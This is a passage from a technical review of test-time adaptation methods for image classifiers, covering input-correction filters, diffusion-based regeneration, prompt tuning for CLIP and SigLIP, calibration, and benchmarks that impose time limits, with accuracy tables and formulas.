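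With DeepAugment alone, almost none of it remained. That network was more accurate on noisy images than the one trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, but less accurate once SuperStAR had corrected the images. An operator who chose a network by its uncorrected accuracy would have picked the wrong one to combine with SuperStAR. The reason is unclear. AugMix's emphasis on consistent predictions may help the network tolerate the smoothing left by noise removal, but the experiment doesn't test this.

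Gaussian noise is also one of SuperStAR's best cases, since half of its actions remove noise and its policy was trained on similar noise. Over all 15 standard corruptions and five severities, the ordinary network's accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%, recovering 7% of the accuracy lost to corruption. Schneider and colleagues gained 11.5 points on the same corruptions by recomputing normalization statistics, which requires no learned policy or library of filters.

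### Snow, blur and fog

SuperStAR lowered accuracy on snowy pictures by 1 to 2 points for all six networks. It also slightly lowered accuracy for all six on frost and on spatter, an additional corruption that imitates drops on the lens. The suitability test labelled less than 1% of the snowy pictures unsuitable. SuperStAR keeps an action only if it reduces the measured distance, so its filters must have brought snowy batches closer to the clean pictures by that measure while making them harder to classify. Snowflakes probably look like noise in a three-number summary, and removing them also smooths the object.

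SuperStAR left all five kinds of blur in the test unchanged. Its suitability test rejected 80% of the images with defocus blur, and no action in its library sharpens an image. Adding more actions would make training harder, because the policy would have many more sequences to explore.

SuperStAR missed a possible gain on fog because its stopping rule ended the process after the first action. The policy would have chosen a contrast filter, and one such filter would have raised the AugMix network's accuracy by 4.15 points. A looser stopping rule can help in other cases too. When Lin and colleagues allowed the distance to rise slightly at each step under the strongest contrast change, SuperStAR found a sequence of five actions that progressively raised the AugMix network's accuracy.

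SuperStAR had mixed results on combinations of corruptions. For impulse noise on brightened images, it raised the accuracy of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix by 9.8 points. For Gaussian noise combined with changed contrast, it did not improve any of the six networks, although it had helped all of them with each corruption separately.

The policy also transferred to CIFAR-100-C after Lin and colleagues retrained only the suitability test. It raised accuracy by up to 8.25 points, but under impulse noise it lowered the accuracy of a network trained with NoisyMix from 79.7% to 76.1%. That network's clean accuracy was 81.3%, so the noise had lowered it by 1.6 points and the correction lowered it by another 3.6. SuperStAR left unshifted images unchanged for every network on both datasets.

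SuperStAR needs a batch of pictures that all have the same problem. If half the pictures are noisy and half are foggy, they all get the same filters. The Wasserstein distance can also rise without any fault in the camera, for example when a batch contains only ships at night. Fuchs and colleagues avoid the need for a batch by applying the distance inside the network. They sort the values that a layer computes for one picture, move them towards the typical sorted values from training, and then move them partway back to preserve the spatial pattern.

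### Regenerating the picture with a diffusion model

SuperStAR can only combine the filters in its library, whereas a diffusion model can in principle redraw any picture, because it has learned to turn noise into images like those in its training set. *Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), which redraws each incoming picture separately. Both the diffusion model and the classifier are trained only on clean pictures and stay fixed afterwards.

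The method first adds random noise ε to the incoming picture x:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Suppose fog has raised a pixel by 0.2 and a is 0.25. The difference between the foggy and the clean pixel shrinks to 0.1, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the noise hides most of the corruption. It also hides the fine details of the object, so the noise must be strong enough to hide the corruption without destroying the information about the class.

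DDA then removes the noise in many small steps:

1. The diffusion model proposes a slightly less noisy picture and estimates what the finished picture will look like.
2. The program shrinks and re-enlarges both this estimate and the original input, which leaves only their coarse structure.
3. It adjusts the proposed picture so that the two coarse versions become more alike, and returns to step 1.

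In symbols, the adjustment in step 3 is

next picture = proposal − w · ∇‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖

where φ keeps the coarse structure, x̂ is the estimate of the finished picture, and w sets the strength of the guidance. Without guidance, a ResNet-50 classified 19.5% of the noise-corrupted pictures correctly after they had been through the diffusion model. With guidance, it classified 48.7% correctly.

Finally, the classifier labels both the original and the regenerated picture, and DDA averages the two sets of probabilities. If the classifier assigns the original 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.25 for fox, and assigns the regenerated picture 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the averages are 0.25, 0.575 and 0.175, so the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". The more confident prediction has more influence on the average. This helps when regeneration ruins a picture and leaves the classifier unsure, but it helps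 little when the classifier is confidently wrong about the ruined picture.

### Gains on noise, losses in fog

At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, DDA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%, recovering 19% of the accuracy lost to corruption. It raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a stronger network, from 45.6% to 49.4%, recovering 10%. On ImageNet-C-bar, the ResNet-50 gained 3.6 percentage points, but two newer networks lost up to one point.

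*Everything to the Synthetic* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the ConvNeXt-B result by corruption. The last column shows Synthetic-Domain Alignment (SDA), the paper's own extension of DDA.

| Corruption | No correction (%) | DDA (%) | SDA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 48.0 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Frosted glass | 14.4 | 30.5 | 35.3 |
| Elastic stretching | 29.5 | 46.9 | 50.2 |
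| Pixelation | 48.1 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
| Motion blur | 39.3 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Brightness | 75.1 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 52.0 | 48.1 | 45.4 |
| Fog | 51.5 | 41.9 | 44.6 |

DDA lowered accuracy under 7 of the 15 corruptions. The guidance explains much of the pattern. Noise is fine detail, which disappears when the program shrinks the picture, so the guidance does not restore it. Fog and contrast changes affect the coarse structure, so the guidance preserves them along with the object. Gao and colleagues report that averaging with the original prediction prevents large drops on fog and contrast, but ConvNeXt-B still lost almost 10 points in fog.

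In Niu and colleagues' tests at this severity, a ResNet-50 reached 33.5% accuracy with recomputed normalization statistics and 47.8% with EATA, both above DDA. Both methods received well-mixed batches with a single corruption. DDA processes each picture separately, so neither the order of the pictures nor the mix of corruptions affects it. When Gao and colleagues sent pictures one at a time or sorted by class, Tent's accuracy was at most 3% with every network they tried. With well-mixed classes in batches of 64, however, a small ConvNeXt reached 51.9% on mixed corruptions with Tent, compared with 44.2% for DDA.

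Guo and colleagues compared the methods across 12 streams with even and uneven mixes of classes and corruptions. The unadapted ResNet-50 averaged 18.3% accuracy and DDA 29.3%. Of ten methods that did not use diffusion, seven scored below the unadapted network, though the best reached 30.3%. DDA is thus a reasonable candidate for unpredictable streams of noisy pictures if the operator can accept slow processing. It took 13.5 seconds per picture in Gao and colleagues' tests.

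### When regeneration changes the object

*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that regenerating an image can push the correct class far down a classifier's ranking. A ResNet-50 misclassified a frost-covered photograph of a European fire salamander as a black and gold garden spider, but the salamander was still among its five most probable classes. After DDA amplified the frost pattern, the network classified the image as a spider web, and the salamander dropped out of its top 25.

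Regeneration can also lower accuracy on clean images. Guo and colleagues passed clean ImageNet photographs through DDA and classified the results. Even at the lowest noise level they considered sufficient for correcting corruptions, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 65.1% for ConvNeXt-B and from 83.4% to 61.6% for Swin-B, a transformer. They noticed no difference between the original and regenerated photographs.

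This weakens one advantage Gao and colleagues see in correcting pictures, which is that people can inspect the result. A person may notice that a salamander has become a web, but not the subtle changes that made these networks lose about 20 points. Gao and colleagues also warn that a diffusion model can reproduce biases in its training pictures and lose important attributes of the input. In a medical image, for example, a rare abnormality might come out looking like normal tissue.

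SDA is meant to adapt the classifier to the regenerated pictures. Guo and colleagues generated 50,000 labelled pictures with a second diffusion model, passed them through DDA's noising and denoising process, and fine-tuned the classifier on the results before deployment. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from DDA's 29.7% to 32.5%. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 pictures gave 31.9%, which suggests that the network mostly learned what regenerated pictures look like and little about the classes. On clean photographs passed through DDA, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B reached 70.6%, 13 points below its original accuracy.

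### Later diffusion methods

SteeringTTA uses the classifier to guide the regeneration. It develops four versions of each picture in parallel and periodically replaces the less promising ones with copies of the better ones. At first it favors versions whose predicted classes were also plausible for the original picture, and later it favors versions with confident predictions. On a small subset of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, a ResNet-50 reached 31.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% with DDA and 18.4% without correction.

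A difference of half a point could easily be chance, since the test used only 500 images per corruption. Even when Yu and colleagues used the correct labels to choose among the versions, accuracy reached only 33.5%. Better selection could therefore add little in this set-up, and larger gains would need a diffusion model that produces better versions.

Fog and contrast remain difficult, and SteeringTTA scored below the uncorrected network on both. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) tested related methods that use diffusion to remove deliberate alterations from images, and found them especially sensitive to ordinary colour changes. It attributed one method's large losses to randomness and approximation in denoising, which amplify the loss of meaningful content.

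*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes two other methods. FDD guides a diffusion model with separate filters for fine and coarse detail, to preserve shape and colour in tasks that label every pixel. TF-Cal skips the repeated denoising and only adjusts the strength of a picture's frequency components towards values typical of the training data. This leaves less room for invented content, but is presumably also less able to repair complicated damage.

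### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation, a simpler method, classifies several altered copies of a picture, such as mirrored or cropped versions, and averages the class probabilities. It needs no batch and no generative model, but it is not designed to remove the corruption. Mirrored or cropped copies of a foggy picture are still foggy, whereas SuperStAR and DDA are designed to bring the picture closer to the training pictures.

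Averaging helps only with errors that differ between the copies. If the error in a class score has variance σ² for each of M copies and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Averaging eight copies with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 44%. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 9%, and no number of copies could bring it above 10%. A crop that excludes a distracting background can change the answer, but if fog makes every copy look like the wrong class, averaging doesn't correct the error.

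Test-time augmentation usually applies the same alterations to every picture. Lin and colleagues point to other versions that select one alteration based on how well the model is predicted to do on it. SuperStAR chooses its filters without using the classifier, so they can be applied with any network, although the DeepAugment results show that the benefit can vary greatly. DDA's last step also averages over two versions of a picture, one of which the diffusion model has tried to repair.

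MEMO also uses altered copies, but it updates the network as well. In Gao and colleagues' tests at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 24.7%, about half of DDA's gain. It lowered the accuracy of a small Swin transformer from 33.1% to 29.5%, while DDA raised it to 40.0%.

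## Adapting CLIP and SigLIP to single images: the TTA-VLM benchmark

CLIP can classify images into classes for which it was given no labelled examples, because the operator supplies the list of classes as text. Researchers have proposed many ways to adapt such vision-language models at runtime. Like MEMO, most of these methods start from altered copies of a single image, so they don't depend on a well-mixed batch. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TTA-VLM, a benchmark that compares 15 of them under the same conditions.

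### Classes written as text

To use CLIP as a classifier, the operator puts each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP's text network turns each of these prompts into a vector t_k, and its image network turns the picture into a vector v of the same length. The probability of class k is

p_k = exp(cos(v, t_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v, t_j)/τ)

Since τ is 0.01, small differences in cosine similarity produce large differences in probability. If a picture's similarities are 0.27 to cat, 0.26 to dog and 0.24 to fox, the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

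The wording of the template therefore affects the answers. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) reports average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP with the image network ViT-B/16 scored 57.2% using the template "a photo of a" and 59.4% when it combined 80 hand-written templates.

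### TPT: a new prompt for every picture

Shu and colleagues' own method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), adjusts the prompt to each picture. The text network represents "a photo of a" as four vectors, which TPT can change by small amounts even if the result no longer corresponds to real words. For each picture, it does the following:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped copies, which gives 64 views including the original.
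2. Classify every view with the standard prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the tenth of the views with the lowest entropy, about six, because a crop that misses the object often gives an uncertain prediction.
4. Average the class probabilities of these views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Move the four prompt vectors one small step in the direction that lowers this entropy.
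6. Classify the original picture with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt for the next picture.

The entropy of the average is low only if the predictions for the different views are confident and mostly agree. If the model assigns 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog for one view, and the reverse for another, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33 but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

TPT raised the average over the four shifted sets from 57.2% to 60.8%. Combining 80 templates had already achieved about 60% of that gain without any adaptation. Discarding uncertain views doubled TPT's gain with a ResNet-50 image network, where accuracy rose from 40.7% to 42.3% without this filter and to 43.9% with it.

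### ZERO and TDA: no change to the prompt

ZERO also selects the most confident views, but then predicts the class that ranks first in the most views. It skips the entropy step because, according to its developers, that step hardly changes the average prediction.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, tested this on ImageNet-A by varying one stage at a time. Choosing the views was worth 18.94 percentage points, the way of combining them 2.13, and the entropy step −0.03. Part of the reason is visible in the gradient. With two classes, the entropy L of the average over N views changes with one view's score for cat by

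∂L/∂z = −(1/N) · p(1 − p) · log(p̄/(1 − p̄))

where p is that view's probability for cat and p̄ is the average. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for a view with p = 0.6 but only 0.01 for one with p = 0.99. By keeping the most confident views, TPT keeps those that contribute least to its update.

TPT nevertheless gained 7 points on ImageNet-A in Sheng and colleagues' tests. It makes its final prediction from the original image, so its update probably helps by carrying over information from the crops on which the model is most confident. ZERO predicts directly from those crops and gained 12 points.

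TDA uses earlier pictures instead of crops. It stores the features of confidently classified pictures in one memory and those of uncertain ones in another, both sorted by predicted class. It then uses both memories to adjust later predictions. For example, a blurry picture of a cat can get a higher score for cat if it resembles several stored cat pictures. TDA needs no gradients, but its predictions depend on which pictures came before.

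### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

Sheng and colleagues built TTA-VLM because many papers had copied the results of rival methods from earlier publications, which used different model files, templates and test procedures. They tested 8 methods that adapt to each image separately and 7 that learn from a stream of images. They used 15 datasets: ImageNet, four shifted versions of it, and ten specialised collections covering subjects such as aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images.

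Every method started from the same model files and, in the main comparison, the same template. The single-picture methods received the same 64 AugMix views, and the streaming methods received pictures one at a time in a fixed order. Sheng and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended instead of tuning them on the test labels, as Zhao and colleagues had done in TTAB.

TTA-VLM also tested SigLIP, which has the same two-network design as CLIP but learns to judge each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the four shifted versions of ImageNet.

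| Method | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | SigLIP, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 40.70 | 57.20 | 67.34 |
| TPT | 43.83 | 60.80 | 68.23 |
| C-TPT | 42.71 | 59.33 | 67.81 |
| RLCF | 44.17 | 61.37 | 62.92 |
| ZERO | 44.24 | 62.48 | 72.44 |
| TDA | 42.24 | 58.62 | – |
| DMN | 44.48 | 62.52 | – |
| BoostAdapter | 44.86 | 62.04 | – |

C-TPT is a version of TPT designed to protect calibration. DMN stores features of earlier images, and BoostAdapter combines this kind of memory with crops of the current image.

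Sheng and colleagues conclude that later methods have improved little on TPT. That is fair for CLIP with a ResNet-50, where the best method beats TPT by only one point, but less so for SigLIP, where ZERO gained 5.1 points and TPT 0.9. About 80% of ZERO's gain, however, came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 61.8%, and ZERO gained nothing on sketches. Cropping may help on ImageNet-A because it can enlarge the object or remove a misleading background.

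RLCF lowered SigLIP's accuracy by 4.4 points. It uses a CLIP model to reward answers that seem to match the picture, so it probably shifted SigLIP's answers towards those of the CLIP model, which is less accurate.

### Better answers, but nearly the same gap

With ViT-B/16, unadapted CLIP scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet, 60.8% on ImageNetV2 and 46.2% on sketches. TPT recovered 43% of the lost accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 9% on sketches. This share is not meaningful for the overall average, which includes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, because those two datasets have only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

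Even these shares overstate how much TPT corrected for the shift, because it also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 2.2 points. The gap between ordinary ImageNet and ImageNetV2 narrowed only from 5.9 to 5.6 points, and the gap between ordinary ImageNet and the sketches widened from 20.6 to 21.0. On these two sets, TPT slightly improved CLIP's accuracy in general but did little to correct for the shift.

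Switching from CLIP to unadapted SigLIP with the same kind of image network added 10.1 points, about twice the 5.3 points that the best adaptation method added to CLIP. The two models differ in both training images and training loss, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gain. On ImageNet-A, however, unadapted SigLIP scored 45.1%, lower than both unadapted CLIP (47.8%) and CLIP with ZERO (59.8%). SigLIP with ZERO had the highest average in the table, so an operator who can choose the model may benefit from both switching to SigLIP and adapting it.

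### Specialised pictures and other implementations

On the ten specialised datasets, methods that store information from earlier test images did better than those that use only crops of the current image. CLIP with ViT-B/16 averaged 63.7% accuracy without adaptation, 63.9% with ZERO, 64.9% with TPT and 66.3% with TDA. The best method, ECALP, reached 68.0% by linking test images and class prompts in a graph and spreading labels along the links.

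More than 40% of TDA's average gain came from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where it raised accuracy from 42.2% to 53.3%. ZERO lowered EuroSAT accuracy from 42.2% to 37.3%, and with SigLIP from 41.3% to 24.5%. This may be because cropping a satellite image can remove the surroundings that distinguish one land use from another.

Memory is also vulnerable to uneven classes. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation on batches that contained few of the classes and on streams that were not randomly mixed. Existing methods systematically made the models less robust under these conditions, so the problem with uneven classes in TTAB also affects vision-language models.

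Results also differ between implementations. Vempati, Kadava and Mopuri, in *IMA & TMA*, tested several of the same methods with CLIP ViT-B/16 on the four shifted sets. TPT scored 59.9%, close to Sheng and colleagues' figure. But R-TPT, which was designed to resist deliberately altered pictures, scored 56.3% in their test and 61.6% in TTA-VLM. The unadapted model scored 57.2% in both, so R-TPT reduced accuracy in *IMA & TMA* but improved it in TTA-VLM.

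### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

Every method for which Sheng and colleagues measured calibration made it worse on average. The table gives the expected calibration error of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in percentage points, so 6 means 0.06 on the usual scale.

| Method | Ten specialised datasets | ImageNet and its four shifted versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| C-TPT | 6.61 | 12.01 |
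| TDA | 9.21 | 11.53 |
| TPT | 11.30 | 16.44 |
| DMN | 12.89 | 20.15 |
| BoostAdapter | 17.25 | 25.00 |
| RLCF | 20.26 | 28.81 |
| ECALP | 32.21 | 52.95 |

ECALP was the most accurate method on the specialised datasets but also the worst calibrated. ZERO is missing from the calibration comparison because its votes don't provide a confidence estimate.

Entropy updates also strengthen wrong answers, so they can raise confidence faster than accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet, TPT raised accuracy from 58.2% to 60.7%, while calibration error rose from 2.0 to 11.3 points. Sheng and colleagues favour overconfidence as the explanation. If it accounts for nearly all of that error, the adapted model was about 72% confident on average and right 61% of the time.

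Choosing views by confidence adds to the problem. Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that a crop covering only 8% of a picture can land on the background and still get a confident prediction. TPT would then keep this crop and might discard a less confident view that contains the object.

TDA also made CLIP overconfident, even though it doesn't minimize entropy. A likely reason is that its stored pictures raise the scores of classes CLIP already tends to predict, which widens the gap between the leading class and the rest.

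If a system sends low-confidence images to a person, adaptation can let more wrong answers pass its confidence threshold. An operator who adds TPT to such a system therefore needs to set the threshold again, using labelled images and the adapted model.

### Unfamiliar and altered pictures

Sheng and colleagues tested whether adaptation makes unfamiliar objects harder to detect. They removed half the classes from each specialised dataset's list and treated pictures of those classes as unfamiliar. They then calculated the probability that a familiar picture gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, where 50% is chance. This probability was 66.2% for unadapted CLIP with a ResNet-50, 64.6% with TPT and 63.6% with ZERO.

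These losses are small, and CLIP was already poor at the task. It scored 31.0% on aircraft, so it usually assigned higher confidence to unfamiliar aircraft than to familiar ones. Confidence alone is therefore a weak safeguard against unfamiliar objects, with or without adaptation.

When the stream included unfamiliar pictures, most of the streaming methods lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy on familiar ones, though two lost 1.2 and 2.1. Deliberately altered pictures did more harm. Mixing them into the stream lowered TDA's average accuracy on the unaltered pictures from 58.1% to 56.5%, which removed three quarters of its gain. On EuroSAT it lost the whole gain. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods stored the altered pictures in memory and compared later pictures with them.

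Although adaptation weakened some safeguards, ZERO made CLIP much more accurate on images altered to fool it. CLIP with ViT-B/16 averaged 1.8% accuracy on these images without adaptation, 1.9% with TPT and 37.7% with ZERO. The alterations were designed to fool unadapted CLIP on the whole image, and cropping probably disrupts them. An attacker who knew that the system used ZERO might succeed more often.

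### Protecting calibration costs accuracy

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, noticed that prompts with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Among 80 templates, those that spread the class vectors further apart were better calibrated. The correlation between spread and calibration error averaged −0.70 for CLIP with a ResNet-50 and −0.76 with ViT-B/16. C-TPT therefore adds a term to TPT's objective:

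loss = entropy of the average − λ · (1/K) · Σ_k ‖t_k − t̄‖

Here t̄ is the mean of the K class vectors, and λ sets how much weight the method gives to spreading them apart. The method needs no labels, unlike ordinary temperature scaling.

In TTA-VLM, C-TPT's calibration error on the specialised datasets was within one point of unadapted CLIP's. On ImageNet and its shifted versions, C-TPT's error was lower than TPT's but still twice that of unadapted CLIP. C-TPT's accuracy gain on the four shifted sets was also about a third smaller than TPT's.

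O-TPT, a later method that pushes the class vectors towards right angles to one another, lowers calibration error further than C-TPT but also loses more accuracy. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, compared it with TPT and C-TPT using CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and its shifted versions. They left a random share of the images unadapted and averaged the results over all possible shares, giving small shares more weight. The average calibration error was 8.8 points for TPT, 5.5 for C-TPT and 4.3 for O-TPT, and average accuracy was 61.3%, 60.5% and 59.4%, respectively.

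We can estimate the gain from adapting every picture from these averages, because random skipping reduces the gain in proportion to the share of pictures skipped, and the weighting is equivalent to skipping one third of them. Unadapted accuracy is 59.1%, so full adaptation would add about 3.3 percentage points with TPT, 2.0 with C-TPT and 0.5 with O-TPT. O-TPT has the best calibration of the three but loses most of the accuracy gain.

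Newer proposals include *D-TPT* (2025), which is meant to calibrate prompt tuning by maximizing a different entropy, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), which returns to temperature scaling.

### Adapting fewer pictures and choosing better crops

Most adaptations don't change whether the answer is correct. Jiang and colleagues found that on datasets such as ImageNet and EuroSAT, TPT corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 10% of cases. In the rest, it either left correctness unchanged or made a right answer wrong.

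The method checks whether the model predicts the same class, with similar probabilities, for the original picture and the crops it classifies confidently, and adapts only if it doesn't. When the method skipped adaptation for 85% of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 68.9% when TPT adapted to every picture, and processing time fell from 7.8 to 2.6 hours. Calibration barely improved on average, so skipping mainly saves time.

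Choosing crops better could in principle improve accuracy much more. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that when the averaged answer was wrong, at least one crop gave the right answer 49% to 73% of the time. On images with such a crop, entropy ranked right crops above wrong ones no better than chance. Selecting crops by entropy gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for random selection and 84.0% for a selector that knew the correct label.

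No label-free method is likely to come close to that last figure, because knowing the correct label makes the task far easier. Sukumar and Thayasiyam did find that how much of the picture each crop covers is a useful signal, which TPT and similar methods ignore. Ranking crops by size as well as entropy raised accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. However, they chose how to weight size against entropy, and how many crops to keep, by testing on other labelled pictures from the same dataset, which an operator without labels could not do.

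## Adapting under a time limit: the Tempora evaluation

In most tests of runtime correction, the next batch of images arrives only when the method has finished with the last one. TPT classifies 64 views of each picture and then updates its prompt, but the time this takes doesn't affect its benchmark accuracy. A motorway camera keeps recording while the program adapts, so a slow method either misses images or classifies them late. Accuracy measured without a time limit therefore overstates how useful a slow method would be.

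### A stream that does not wait

In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) were the first to test adaptation methods on images that arrive at a constant rate. They set that rate to match the speed of the source model running without any correction. A method that takes k times as long as the source model adapts to only one batch in k, and the latest version of the model classifies the batches in between.

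On average, k was 1 for batch statistics, 3 for Tent, 54 for MEMO and 810 for DDA, the diffusion-based method. Each ImageNet-C condition has about 780 batches of 64 images, so DDA would still be regenerating the first batch when the last one arrived. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Stream waits (%) | Constant speed (%) |
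| --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Batch statistics | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| SHOT | 40.1 | 40.9 |
| Tent | 42.7 | 38.4 |
| SAR | 43.8 | 36.6 |
| EATA | 48.0 | 44.4 |
| MEMO | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| DDA | 35.6 | 18.0 |

SHOT did slightly better when it skipped batches. Skipping also helped SHOT and Tent when Alfarra and colleagues joined all the corruptions into one stream without resets, probably because fewer updates meant less overfitting to the early corruptions. But skipping hurt RoTTA, which learns from a memory of past images. On CIFAR-10-C with uneven classes, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 51.0%, below the source model's 56.5%. Alfarra and colleagues explain that a slower RoTTA stores a less varied set of images.

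The setup behind these results favors slow methods because it assumes that a second copy of the model can classify images while the first one adapts. The first version of the paper, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, includes a test with only one copy, in which images that arrive while the model is busy get a random answer. Tent's accuracy was 13.0%, EATA's 14.7% and SAR's 7.4%, all below the source model's, while batch statistics still reached 33.3%.

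### Deadlines, delays and budgets

Tempora, which Sreeram and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also allows only one copy of the model. It measures time in milliseconds, so an operator can enter a real camera's frame rate. The program can keep one waiting batch in memory, which takes about 37 MB.

This small buffer can determine whether a method looks useful. In one test, batches arrived every 39.9 ms, and the batch-statistics method took 41.1 ms to process each one. Without the buffer, the method was still busy when the next batch arrived, so it missed that batch and sat idle until the following one. It served 50.1% of the batches and ranked below plain inference. With the buffer, it served 97.2% and ranked first.

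Tempora has three settings, each with its own measure of utility. Under hard deadlines, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the program loses those it cannot process in time:

utility = share of batches served × accuracy on served batches

Utility is the share of batches a method serves multiplied by its accuracy on them, so a method that serves half the batches needs more than 36% accuracy to beat a source model that serves every batch at 18%. When batches arrived every 39.9 ms, ETA (EATA without its penalty) served 41.0% of them with 45.6% accuracy, for a utility of 18.7%. It would have needed 75% accuracy to match the 30.8% utility of batch statistics. SAR was so slow that it would have needed 149.5%, so even perfect accuracy would not have been enough.

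In the second setting, late answers lose value gradually. This suits an app that tags photographs, where people will wait a little but not for long. Each answer's accuracy is multiplied by

value = 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

Here λ is the time plain inference needs, d is the delay beyond that, and T is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. With λ at 39.9 ms and T at 100 ms, ETA takes 97.7 ms per batch, so its delay is 57.8 ms and its answers have a value of 0.51. Its 48.4% accuracy therefore counts as 24.7%.

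Most of that delay is spent waiting for the model to finish updating on the previous batch. ETA predicts after about 41 ms, then takes another 57 ms to update the model. Sreeram and colleagues assume that users send a new batch as soon as the last answer arrives. If users paused for 100 ms first, the update would finish during the pause and ETA would lose almost nothing.

The third setting limits the total extra computation, as for a drone that must finish inspecting a field before its battery runs out. The method adapts until it has used its budget of extra seconds. The model then stays fixed for the remaining images, and utility is its average accuracy over the whole stream.

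### Which method wins under which pressure

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, using a ResNet-50, batches of 64 and a desktop graphics card. They used 16 time settings, which gives 240 evaluations per method. Three of the methods are new to this comparison:

- NEO keeps a running average of the features that enter the last layer and subtracts it from each batch.
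- DeYO shuffles patches of each picture and learns only from pictures whose prediction suffers, since the others probably depend on texture alone.
- CMF filters its weight updates and keeps pulling the weights back towards the source model.

SHOT-IM is a version of SHOT. The table gives utility in per cent, averaged over the corruptions.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No time limit | Batch every 40 ms | Batch every 80 ms | Value halves at 100 ms | Budget of 8 s |
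| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain inference | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| LAME | 40.3 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Batch statistics | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 34.9 | 22.0 | 40.6 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 39.2 | 24.7 | 46.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 27.7 | 18.1 | 40.5 |
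| DeYO | 129.7 | 48.8 | 14.3 | 29.4 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 46.6 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 16.6 | 12.4 | 36.6 |

Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 corruptions and DeYO on the other five. With a time limit, CMF lost in 211 of the 240 evaluations, trailing the winner by 15 percentage points on average, and in 79 it did worse than plain inference. Without a limit, CMF was less than one percentage point more accurate than ETA and took 64% longer, so a moderate time limit is enough to reverse their order. The count of 211 depends on how many strict settings Sreeram and colleagues chose to include, and is weak evidence of how often an operator would face them.

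ETA won the most evaluations, 103, mainly under moderate time pressure. Batch statistics won 55, mostly under the tightest deadlines and the shortest response times, and SHOT-IM won 26 under small budgets. CMF led again when time was plentiful. With a budget of 32 seconds, about as long as plain inference takes for the whole stream, it won on 14 of the 15 corruptions.

The best method also depends on the type of corruption. With batches arriving every 40 ms, ETA was still the best method on images with changed contrast, where the source model was only 5.4% accurate. On brightened images, where the source model was 59.1% accurate, batch statistics did better than ETA even with 80 ms per batch.

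With the smallest budget, one second of extra computation, ETA could adapt to only 18 of the 781 batches, and its accuracy afterwards was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The time limit had little to do with this collapse. ETA's program had discarded the normalization statistics from training and relied on running averages from those few batches. When Sreeram and colleagues kept the training statistics, ETA's utility rose from 0.5% to 22.7% under impulse noise and from 1.6% to 66.5% on brightened images. Nado and colleagues had reused the statistics of a single batch with little loss, so the fault is probably in how these programs build up their averages. An operator who plans to stop adapting after a while should check for this fault.

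All results come from a single run with each method's default settings. Images from different classes arrived well mixed, which favours most of the methods but not LAME. LAME did worse than plain inference in all 240 evaluations.

### Stronger models leave less to gain

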